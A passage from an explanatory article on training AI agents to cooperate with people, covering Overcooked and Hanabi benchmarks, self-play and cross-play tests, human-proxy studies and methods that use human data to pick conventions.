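# Designing AI agents that cooperate well with people

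## Cooperative games, training methods and ways of testing them

Human–AI coordination is a branch of machine learning concerned with programs that share a task with a person. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings and acts, and its success depends on what the person does next. For example, a household robot might clear a table alongside its owner, or a driverless car might reach a junction where another driver is waiting. Most of the research uses small games, because they have fixed rules and a score, and because an experimenter can swap one player for another and measure how the score changes. The two main games are Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game. An agent that does very well in either game when paired with a copy of itself can still be a poor partner for a person.

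### One score for the whole team

Overcooked and Hanabi are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. Unlike in chess, where one player's blunder helps the other, a mistake in these games lowers the reward for everyone.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. Write π for the agent's policy and ρ for the partner's. If a game lasts T steps and the team receives the reward r(t) at step t, the expected joint return is

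S(π, ρ) = E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ]

where E means the average over everything left to chance, such as the shuffle of the cards. S(π, ρ) is simply the average team score when π plays with ρ. (Many papers write J instead of S, and count later rewards slightly less than early ones.) The formula has two slots, and that matters more than anything else in it: an agent has no score of its own, only a score with a given partner.

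### How agents learn to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives observations and rewards, and an algorithm then shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. When the agent plays with a partner ρ, the algorithm changes the agent's policy π to increase S(π, ρ). Training this way takes a lot of play. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a study of people's preferences in Overcooked, trained its agents over 500 million game steps. No person could play that much, so training needs a substitute for the human partner, and the methods differ mainly in what they use as the substitute.

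Self-play trains the agent with a copy of itself as its partner, so the partner changes whenever the agent does. The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises S(π, π).

A best response to a partner policy ρ, written BR(ρ), is the policy π that maximises the score S(π, ρ). The partner's policy is held fixed, so only the agent adapts. The agent can also train with a partner population, a set of fixed policies it plays with in turn. The best response to a population maximises the average score over the set.

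Behaviour cloning trains a policy π on records of people playing, without using a reward. For each recorded situation o and human action a, training makes the policy more likely to take that action, which amounts to maximising the sum of log π(a | o) over the records. The trained policy imitates the people in the data, including their habits and errors, and has little data on situations that none of them reached.

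### Conventions: two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. If each keeps to their own left, they pass. If each keeps to their own right, they also pass. If one keeps left and the other right, they bump into each other. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used much the same picture to explain why new partners are difficult. With one point for passing and none for a collision, the scores are:

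| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

"Keep left" is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners use it. "Keep right" would work just as well under the rules of the corridor.

Self-play settles on keeping left or keeping right by chance. Suppose the random initial settings make a policy keep left 52 per cent of the time. Its partner is a copy, so keeping left succeeds in 52 per cent of encounters and keeping right in 48. Because keeping left scores slightly higher, the algorithm makes it more likely, which raises its score further. Training ends with a policy that always keeps left. A second run that happens to start at 48 per cent ends with a policy that always keeps right. Each agent scores 1 with a copy of itself, but the two agents score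 0 together. Over many such runs, about half would end up on each side, so agents would score 1 on average with themselves and 0.5 with separately trained partners.

Neither agent has learned the task badly. Each has learned half of an agreement whose other half exists only in its own copy.

### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test coordination. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front, for example to take an onion from a dispenser or put a dish on a counter. Carroll and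 colleagues scored games of 400 steps, so a score of 200 means the team served ten soups in that time.

The difficulty comes from the kitchens, and there are five standard ones. Cramped Room is small, with one pot, and the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages the cooks have separate areas, one close to the onions and the other close to the serving area, so a good team divides the work accordingly. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which the cooks collide unless they travel in compatible directions. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes Forced Coordination as a kitchen where one cook has the ingredients and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving area. Neither can deliver a soup alone, and everything has to cross a counter. Counter Circuit has a long way round, so it is more efficient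 to pass onions across the counter than to carry them, though many players do not see this at first.

These kitchens remain in use, but the scoring varies. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) kept the five layouts and the 20-point reward. *Controllable Complementarity* gave 1 point per dish over 1,000 steps. Strouse and colleagues counted tomato soup deliveries, and their tests between agents ran for 540 steps. Raw Overcooked scores can therefore be compared within a study but rarely between studies.

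In the original game, both cooks see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which each cook sees only the nearby squares and the recipe changes from game to game. In some of its layouts, only one cook can read the recipe. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of these layouts, in which the second cook has to work out the dish from the ingredients the first one carries to the pot.

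### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi, which centres on hidden information, as a test for cooperative AI. Two to five players each hold four or five cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

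On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the published rules, losing all three ends the game with a score of 0, but some studies let the team keep its points, which raises their average scores.

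Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to fully identify the 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. A player told that a single card is red may conclude that it is playable, because a teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Experienced players turn such inferences into explicit systems, such as the "H-group" conventions used on the website hanab.live.

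Agents develop extra meanings for hints in self-play too, and a person need not be able to work out the reasoning behind them. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) examined a pair of agents in which one hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The agents face the same problem as two people passing in a corridor, but with far more than two possible conventions.

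### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is self-play, S(π, π). It measures whether an agent has mastered the task under ideal conditions, and it exposes agents that play badly. It is almost no guide to how well an agent will play with strangers, as the corridor example shows. Hanabi programs have come within half a point of the maximum score in self-play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that averaged 24.61 out of 25.

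Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs that have not played together before. It is the usual test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate with a new partner from the first game without prior agreement. A training method M's cross-play score is the average of S(π, π′), the score that agents π and π′ from different runs of M get together. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one method, SAD, varying the random seed and network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. Hu and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people. They argue that agents that cannot play well with others trained by the same method are unlikely to play well with a human.

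Agents that cooperate well with partners from separate training runs may still cooperate poorly with people. Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of an algorithm named Rainbow arrived at nearly the same Hanabi strategy, mostly using rank hints to mark the newest card as playable. Such agents can play well together even if a human player would interpret the hint differently. Partners from other training methods make the test harder. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) recommend testing with partners from both the same method and other methods, but concede that no selection of methods represents all possible partners. In their experiments, SAD averaged 14.12 with partners from its own method and 11.32 with partners from two others. Hu and colleagues obtained 2.52, rather than 14.12, with a method of the same name,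 so a cross-play score applies only to the pool of agents tested and should not be carried over to another paper.

A low cross-play score also does not show what caused it. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the five Overcooked kitchens. They then recorded games between all pairs of agents, stored every tenth situation, and let each agent practise in self-play from those situations, without ever training it with another agent.

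| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents lose practically no points when paired with strangers, even under ordinary training. In the other three, training from varied starts recovers much of the loss, which suggests that many agents failed because a partner's slightly different movements took them into unfamiliar situations, not because their conventions clashed. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That goes a little far, because a gap of 71 points remains in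 Coordination Ring, and the stored situations came from games between the different agents, so each agent practised in situations the others' habits had produced. Still, an Overcooked cross-play score does not measure clashing conventions alone.

A human proxy is a learned policy that imitates people and replaces them in tests. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen. They used half the games to produce a clone for agents to train with, and the other half to produce a separate clone for the test. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move. In two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones scored well below real players. Strouse and colleagues had the same trouble there with proxies they built themselves, so proxy results from those kitchens deserve less weight.

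More data alone does not fix this. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones of human players on 46,525 games of three-player Hanabi, and the clones still scored zero in about 71 per cent of games when they played each other. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, reduced that to 0.27 per cent. The resulting proxies chose the same move as the recorded human 63 per cent of the time in two-player games and 43 to 44 per cent in three-player games, somewhat less often than the original clones. Proxies like these are cheap to run, can play as many games as needed, and give every research group the same partner. But they represent a narrow group of people, since all the games came from hanab.live players who follow the H-group conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the final check requires games with people.

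Only a study in which real people play with the agent directly measures how well it cooperates with people. In the first such Overcooked test, with 60 people, Carroll and colleagues saw the same pattern as with their proxy, though weaker. They suggest this is partly because people learn an agent's quirks during a game and work around them, which their proxy could not do. A score with people therefore depends on the person's patience and ingenuity as well as the agent's skill, and the study's design affects how much each matters. Carroll and colleagues gave each participant a single type of agent, so that experience with one type could not help with another. Strouse and colleagues had 114 participants play with every type in random order, which let the researchers ask each person which partner they preferred. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with each of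 two agents. They alternated the order of the agents and used the same shuffled deck for two different people to reduce the effect of luck.

Samples of 20, 60 or 114 are much smaller than the 10,000 games that Hu and colleagues ran for each pair of agents in cross-play, and they are too small to show small differences between agents. People also get tired and leave. Bard and colleagues noticed that players in online Hanabi rooms often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so records of finished games overstate how well the players do.

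## Why agents trained with copies of themselves do worse with people

Self-play produced programs that beat the best human players of Go without ever training against a human. Carroll and colleagues argue that these programs can beat people, who play differently from the programs' copies, because Go is competitive. They argue that the same kind of training should fail when the person is a partner. They illustrate the argument with two small game trees and then test it in Overcooked.

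### The same mistake in two games

In both trees the agent moves first, left or right, and the person then does the same. One set of four payoffs reproduces the outcomes that Carroll and colleagues describe for both games:

| | Person goes left | Person goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Agent goes right** | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the game is competitive, so the agent receives the number in the table and the person wants that number to be low. If the agent goes left, a competent opponent also goes left, and the agent gets 1. If the agent goes right, it gets 3 against the opponent's best reply. The agent therefore goes right and expects 3. If the opponent goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

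In a common-payoff game with the same numbers, both players want the 8. The agent goes left and expects the person to go right. If the person goes left by mistake, both players get 1, the worst result in the table.

The competitive agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff, so it gets at least that payoff whatever the person does. The cooperative agent chooses the action with the highest best-case payoff, which assumes the person will do their part to achieve it. If the person does something else, the payoff can fall but not rise, and nothing in the calculation limits how far it falls.

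Self-play in a game like Go pushes an agent towards the minimax policy, which gives the best worst-case result, so human errors do it no harm. Trained programs only approximate that policy, and a determined opponent can exploit the difference. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) had two professional game testers play Capture the Flag against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours of practice on one map, the testers won consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of the time. The testers had to study the agents to beat them, but a cooperative team can fail because of an ordinary mistake.

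A cooperative agent that plans for the worst reply would go right in the table, which secures at least 3 but can never reach 8. A better choice depends on how the partner actually plays. Let p be the probability that the person picks the better reply. Going left then averages 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p, and going right averages 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p, so left is better only if p is above two-thirds. With a partner who chooses well half the time, left averages 4.5 and right averages 5. An agent that assumes a perfect partner sets p to 1 and always goes left. Records of human play are useful because the agent can estimate p from them.

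### Three causes of failure

Expecting an optimal partner can hurt the team. An agent "expects" a move if its own policy works well only when the partner makes that move. Carroll and colleagues give an example from an Overcooked kitchen where the person can easily reach the onions and the agent can easily reach the serving area. One soup is ready and another pot still needs onions. The team does best if the person adds an onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the person is standing near the dishes and seems about to pick one up. An agent that expects optimal play still goes to get a dish, so both cooks go after the same soup and nobody fills the pot.

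A planning program written by Carroll and colleagues comes close to isolating this cause. It computes a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, takes its own first step, and replans after observing what the partner did. It can plan from any position and has no habits from training, so its main weakness is the assumption that the partner will follow the other half of the plan. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than pairs of self-play agents did, but with a human proxy it scored far below a planner that could predict the proxy's moves. Much of the loss seemed to come from speed, because the program planned for a partner who wasted no steps and the proxy was much slower.

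Opaque conventions cause failures even between two excellent players. Someone who plays Hanabi very well using one system of hints will still misread a partner who uses another. The partner's p doesn't matter here, because neither player has made an error by the standards of their own system.

An agent can also fail by acting senselessly in a situation that never arose in training, even when success doesn't depend on a convention. Gessler and colleagues designed a guessing game to show this. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb then lights up, and its number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. He needs no agreement with Alice, because the bulb's number is enough to identify the animal.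 Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed with one another, since each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alices from all ten runs.

Any of these causes could produce the same collision in a narrow kitchen, but each needs a different remedy. A model of human error corrects the agent's expectation that its partner will act optimally, but it won't teach the agent a human convention unless that convention is in the data. Wider training familiarizes the agent with more situations but doesn't make two incompatible conventions compatible.

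### Training with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent does better with people if it has trained with even a crude imitation of one. They had made two clones for each kitchen, and they used one as the agent's training partner and the other as the human proxy. Before training either clone, they discarded games that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the clones imitate pairs who cooperated at least passably. Because they had only about 16 games per kitchen, they represented each situation with 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest pot.

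They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. Call it the human-aware agent. In most kitchens, training with the clone from the start went wrong: a competent clone earned reward by itself, and the agent never learned to cook. So the researchers began with self-play and gradually replaced it. If C is the clone and w is the current share of self-play, training increases

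w · S(π, π) + (1 − w) · S(π, C)

In Cramped Room, w stayed at 1 for the first 500,000 game steps, then fell linearly to 0 by step 3 million and stayed there. By the end, the agent was learning a best response to the clone. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone and an idle agent earns nothing, so training used the clone from the start.

The comparison agents learned without human data, through either self-play or population-based training. In population-based training, several agents train with one another, and the algorithm periodically replaces the weakest with a copy of the strongest that has slightly different training settings. Carroll and colleagues used a population of three agents.

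### Results with the human proxy

Each agent played 100 simulated games with the proxy in every kitchen, for each of five training runs. The self-play and population-trained agents had scored very well with themselves, but they struggled to match a plain clone used as the agent. The human-aware agent did much better than either.

A slow partner lowers everyone's score, so the drop from self-play to play with the proxy overstates how badly an agent coordinates. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a further agent with the proxy itself, as an estimate of the best score anyone could get with that partner. If H is the proxy, the total drop splits into two parts:

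S(π, π) − S(π, H) = [S(π, π) − S(BR(H), H)] + [S(BR(H), H) − S(π, H)]

The first bracket is the drop in score from having a less skilled partner. The second is the drop that occurs because the agent's policy does not suit that partner, and only this drop is due to the agent. The second drop was large for the self-play agents. The human-aware agent came closer to the best score but did not reach it, because the clone it had trained with differed from the proxy.

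That difference hurt a planner far more. A human-aware planner scored well with the proxy when it was given the proxy's exact policy, but it could do much worse when it was given the training clone's policy instead, because the two players fell into loops that lasted for the rest of the game. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from both players to keep the computation manageable, so nothing broke the loops. An inaccurate model of people can therefore harm an agent that relies on it rigidly, and a later line of research tries to build better models.

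### The study with 60 people

The researchers recruited 60 people, aged 20 to 59, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. The human-aware agent outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Teams of a person and the human-aware agent also outscored pairs of people in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages.

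Across all kitchens, the type of agent made a statistically significant difference, F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01. The F value compares the variation between types of agent with the variation among games with the same type. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

This result is less certain than it looks from those figures. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 of the 300 games. Some were broken or too short, and in the others people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they knew it was a program and wanted to see where it would fail. The researchers excluded similar numbers of games for each agent: 15 for the population-trained agent, 11 for the self-play agent and 15 for the human-aware agent. When they put the uncooperative games back, the human-aware agent's lead over self-play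 narrowly missed significance (p = .06), but its lead over population-based training remained significant. The overall test gave F(2, 250) = 4.10, which corresponds to a p of about .02, although the paper's appendix prints p < .01. Each person also contributed up to five games, and the degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated those games as independent, which tends to overstate certainty.

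So the evidence that human data beat plain self-play with real people is suggestive, and the evidence against population-based training is somewhat firmer. The results from the kitchens where the human-aware agent did not do better fit the explanation. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones imitated people poorly, so the agent had trained with a partner that behaved unlike real people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent trained badly for the other starting position and left most of the hard work to its partner.

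### What went wrong in the kitchens, and how people coped

In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents learned to use only the upper of two pots, but people use both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver soup from the upper pot while the person was filling the lower one. The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-trained agents usually moved as if everyone would travel in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, for any given part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so they kept bumping into the agent head-on until they gave way. The human-aware agent sometimes led and sometimes followed. When it carried a dish to collect soup, it took the shorter path even with a person in the way, but when it carried onions, it tended to take whichever route the person had left free.

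In Cramped Room, the agents trained without human data always delivered soup by stepping right and then down, even when the person was blocking the right-hand corner and stepping down first would have worked just as well. People noticed this and learned to keep out of that corner.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning explains why the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. A rigid agent loses points each time the proxy walks into its path, but a person who learns to step around it recovers much of that score. The human-aware agent gains less from this learning because it has fewer odd habits to work around. It also could not learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts, because the clone it trained with never adapted. The explanation is a guess based on watching the games. One way to check it would be to see whether scores with self-play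 agents rose as a game went on, but the researchers do not report this.

A second reason is probably that the training clone and the proxy came from the same small collection of games, which gave the human-aware agent an advantage with the proxy that it could not have with strangers. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives some support for this. It compared how people and cloned models divided the work in three of the kitchens, measured by each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions placed in pots. The clones showed only part of the range found among people.

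Self-play agents may still be much worse to work with even when the gap in score is smaller. The team can keep its points because the person always steps aside and does all the adjusting.

### Did the clone help only by adding noise?

Clones of human players act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one exposes an agent to many situations it would not otherwise meet. This exposure alone could have made the agent more robust, in which case the clone's resemblance to a person would not matter.

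Carroll and colleagues raised this objection but thought it unlikely. They argued that population-based training is meant to produce more robust agents than self-play, yet its agents failed in much the same way. They added that planners can handle any situation and still did badly when they expected an optimal partner.

Neither reply settles the matter. A population of three agents with the same network design, all trained to score highly with one another, may offer little variety. The planners show that an agent can fail even when no situation is unfamiliar to it. This is evidence that expecting a partner to play optimally is harmful, but it doesn't show how much of the self-play agents' trouble came from unfamiliar situations. A more direct test, which the study does not include, would replace the clone with a partner that is just as random but not modelled on people.

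The researchers conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost score. They proposed training one agent to work in any kitchen, instead of a separate agent for each. Such an agent would meet far more situations and might have to learn general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use. If it cooperated well with people after training only through self-play, the case for using human data would be much weaker.

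Later work has strengthened the objection. Gessler and colleagues recovered much of the performance lost between separately trained Overcooked agents by varying only the starting states, without human data. They also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware ones. When a person left dishes on several counters in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. This play was informal and unscored, but it suggests that training with the clone had not exposed the human-aware agents to enough situations either.

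Training from varied starts, however, does not teach an agent what a new partner's signals mean. Gessler and colleagues showed this with new kitchens, including one where only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can press a button to show it to the other, which loses points, or can signal it without a penalty, for instance by leaving an ingredient on the counter. Self-play agents developed their own penalty-free signals. They averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with agents from other runs. Training from varied starts raised the second average only to −17. Across six such kitchens, agents trained this way still lost between 54 and 230 points when paired with an unfamiliar agent.

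All of these scores come from games between agents, so they show only that noise could explain part of the human-aware agent's lead. Several groups have since trained agents on many kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues suggested. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combined that approach with varied partners and tested the result with 73 people.

### Mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

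Two well-known cases seem to contradict this. Dota 2 is a video game where two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2019) trained a system called OpenAI Five by having copies of it control every character, and it beat the world champions. At the same event, OpenAI staged a match between two teams, each with two people and three agents. OpenAI had assumed that cooperation with people would need special training and was "very surprised this worked as well as it did". Its testers reported that they felt supported by their agent teammates and learned from them.

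A player known as Sheever recalled that an agent teammate had sacrificed its character to back her up, as if it trusted her to know what she was doing, which she did not. She found this touching. It also looks much like the behavior of an agent that expects its partner to play optimally. A policy trained with copies of itself may follow a teammate into a fight because a copy would only have started a fight worth joining.

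The match cannot show how well the agents coordinated. Both teams combined people and agents, so a mixed team had to win, and there was no other kind of teammate for comparison. According to a Berkeley blog post quoted in *Machines Collaborating with Humans* (2019), "some issues did arise" in the discussion after the game. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 people later played in the public cooperative mode, which shows wide interest but was not a controlled test.

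Better evidence comes from Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flags, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to base. Jaderberg and colleagues invited 40 people with experience of such games and randomly assigned them to teams with people or agents. The players did not know which type of agent they had and could not talk to one another. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5 per cent of the time. In a survey reported in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

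Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 of these agents together rather than by plain self-play, with changing teammates and opponents and newly generated maps for each game. Carroll and colleagues thought similar variety might make human data less necessary, so the result does not show that practice with copies is enough.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that in both games the advantage may have come from the agents' individual ability. A strong player can win fights and carry flags with little help, whereas in Forced Coordination a cook cannot serve any soup without working with the other. The Capture the Flag agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80 per cent of their tags hit, compared with 48 per cent for people.

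Fast reflexes explain only part of the agents' success. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that saw the game with a 267-millisecond delay, and strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games against them. But slowing the agents down does not separate individual ability from coordination, because individual ability also includes navigating a new map and judging when to defend.

The 5 per cent figure is just as ambiguous. Two identical pairs of agents would each win about half of their decided games, but when a person replaced one agent, that pair almost always lost. The person may have been the weaker player, or the remaining agent may have played in a way that suited another agent and made poor use of the person's abilities. Telling these apart would require the same people to play with a teammate trained to suit them, as Carroll and colleagues did with their proxy, but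 neither project trained one.

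## Training on human data

To train an agent that works well with people, researchers need some model of how people play. The simplest is a clone, like the one Carroll and colleagues used as a training partner in Overcooked. Clones have faults that more data alone does not fix, and most of the methods below try to fix one of them.

### The faults of a simple clone

A model trained to imitate people often plays worse than they do. The chess program Maia learned to predict human moves from roughly 10 million online games at each of several skill levels. Its strongest version imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, yet Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) judge in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that it plays clearly below a rating of 1950 except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. This is probably because Maia picks moves without looking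 ahead, so it misses those that strong players find when they have time to calculate. Models trained on the games of top Go experts likewise reached only mid-expert level on online servers.

Averaging over many players can also make a clone play better. The weakest versions of Maia seem to outplay the people they imitate, because different players make different mistakes and the most common move in a position avoids many of them. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on Hanabi games that averaged 15.88 points, and it averaged 19.72 when playing with a copy of itself. They attribute the difference partly to the clone always making the move it rates most likely. The recorded players ranged from novices to experts, so the clone may still fall short of the stronger ones.

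Situations outside the training data cause clones more trouble. One odd move can put the game in a state that no recorded player reached. The clone may then respond poorly, which takes the game even further from the data. This is probably part of the reason Overcooked clones got stuck walking into each other and Hanabi clones lost so many games outright.

An agent that trains with a clone can also learn to exploit the clone's faults. It may discover a strange move that happens to make the clone play slightly better but would confuse a person or make them give up on the game. Hu and colleagues suspect that this happened with their clone. An agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23.19 points, a high score with such a weak partner. That agent trained only with the clone, so nothing in its training favored moves that a person would understand.

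### Choosing a convention from a few observations

Self-play can teach an agent how to do a task. What it cannot supply is the convention that a particular group of people happens to follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, therefore use human data only for the convention. Their method adds a small imitation term to ordinary self-play, so that training increases

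expected reward + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over a small set of observed situations s and the actions a that members of the group took in them. The number λ sets how much the observations count.

In the corridor, self-play magnifies whatever slight preference a policy starts with. Suppose a policy keeps left 52 per cent of the time. If the agent is also trained on data from a few people who keep right, the imitation term can make the policy keep right more than half the time, and self-play then strengthens that preference.

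A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which training ends in that convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that correcting the starting policy to match the observations never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, and that some observation always enlarges it. The proof covers games in which following a convention becomes more worthwhile as one's partner moves closer to it. It also assumes a simpler learning rule, in which the players take turns switching to a best response. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up with the same aim, says that starting from a model trained on such data can only help, which is a broader claim than the theorem.

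Keeping the imitation term throughout training can create stable outcomes that the original game doesn't have. For example, suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is stable, and so is everyone choosing B. If imitating the data keeps one player on A permanently, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B. Gradually reducing λ to zero removes this risk, although a constant λ of 1 caused no visible harm in the experiments.

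In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's three experiments, ten agents drove around a grid towards their goals and lost points for collisions. Over 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A new agent trained with 20 observations, two from each driver, fitted in with the group it joined. A clone, trained only to imitate the same observations, drove badly.

In the second game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Cloning alone produced good speakers, since a speaker only has to match three goals to three symbols. With fewer than 1,024 observations, it produced very poor listeners, because a listener also has to learn how to move. Combining self-play with a fairly small number of observations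 taught listeners both what the symbols meant and how to move.

In the third game, two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or work together to catch a stag worth 5 points to both. Agents trained by self-play alone did not learn to hunt the stag in any run, because hunting earns nothing unless the partner hunts too. The researchers had to alter the rewards to create a partner that hunted. Agents trained with the new method and a moderate number of observations of that partner often learned to hunt under the normal rewards, and scored higher than two agents trained together without data.

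These experiments used only simulated partners, so they show that the method can select a convention but not that it works with people. The method also assumes that the group follows one stable convention. Hu and colleagues point out that a large collection of games from many players may not meet this condition, because it mixes people of different skill levels.

### Separating the task from the partner

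A basketball player who joins a new team does not have to relearn dribbling, only what the teammates' hand signals mean. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built this division into the structure of an agent. One part of its neural network, g, is shared across all partners and learns the task. A separate part, hᵢ, learns the conventions of partner i. The agent multiplies their outputs to choose an action:

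πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · hᵢ(a | z)

Here z is information about the situation s that the task part passes on, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Either part of the product could learn everything, so Shih and colleagues add a penalty whenever g differs from the average of the agent's policies across its training partners. Suppose both players must pick the same one of four levers, and only levers 2 and 4 give a reward. If half the partners always pick lever 2 and half always pick lever 4, the penalty pushes g towards 50 per cent for each. The partner-specific part, h, then shifts the choice to that partner's lever. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps g and learns a new h, so it wastes few tries on levers 1 and 3. If only one lever gave a reward, g would put almost all its weight there, and a new partner would hardly change the agent's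 choice.

The same design should help when the task is new but the partner is familiar, provided that people carry their conventions over. Shih and colleagues tested whether people do this with 23 pairs, who played a lever game online from separate rooms and could communicate only by seeing each other's choices. Each pair had five tries at three problems and then faced three new ones. One new problem rewarded the same two levers as before. Pairs matched each other on the first try much more often in that problem than in one that rewarded a different two levers.

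People in this study played with one another, not with the agents. The agents' partners came from self-play, from rules the researchers wrote, or, in one lever experiment, from the human pairs' recorded choices. With those partners, the agent with the penalty generally adapted fastest, including in one-colour Hanabi. The mathematical model behind the design also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choices in others. That assumption suits the lever game but fits full Hanabi poorly, where a single hint can reveal which system of hints a player uses.

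### Staying close to human play

Jacob and colleagues wanted a program that plays better than a clone without ceasing to play like a person. Their method, called piKL, starts with a clone, known as the anchor policy. The program looks ahead to estimate the value Q(a) of each possible action, meaning the reward it can expect after taking it. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_anchor(a) )

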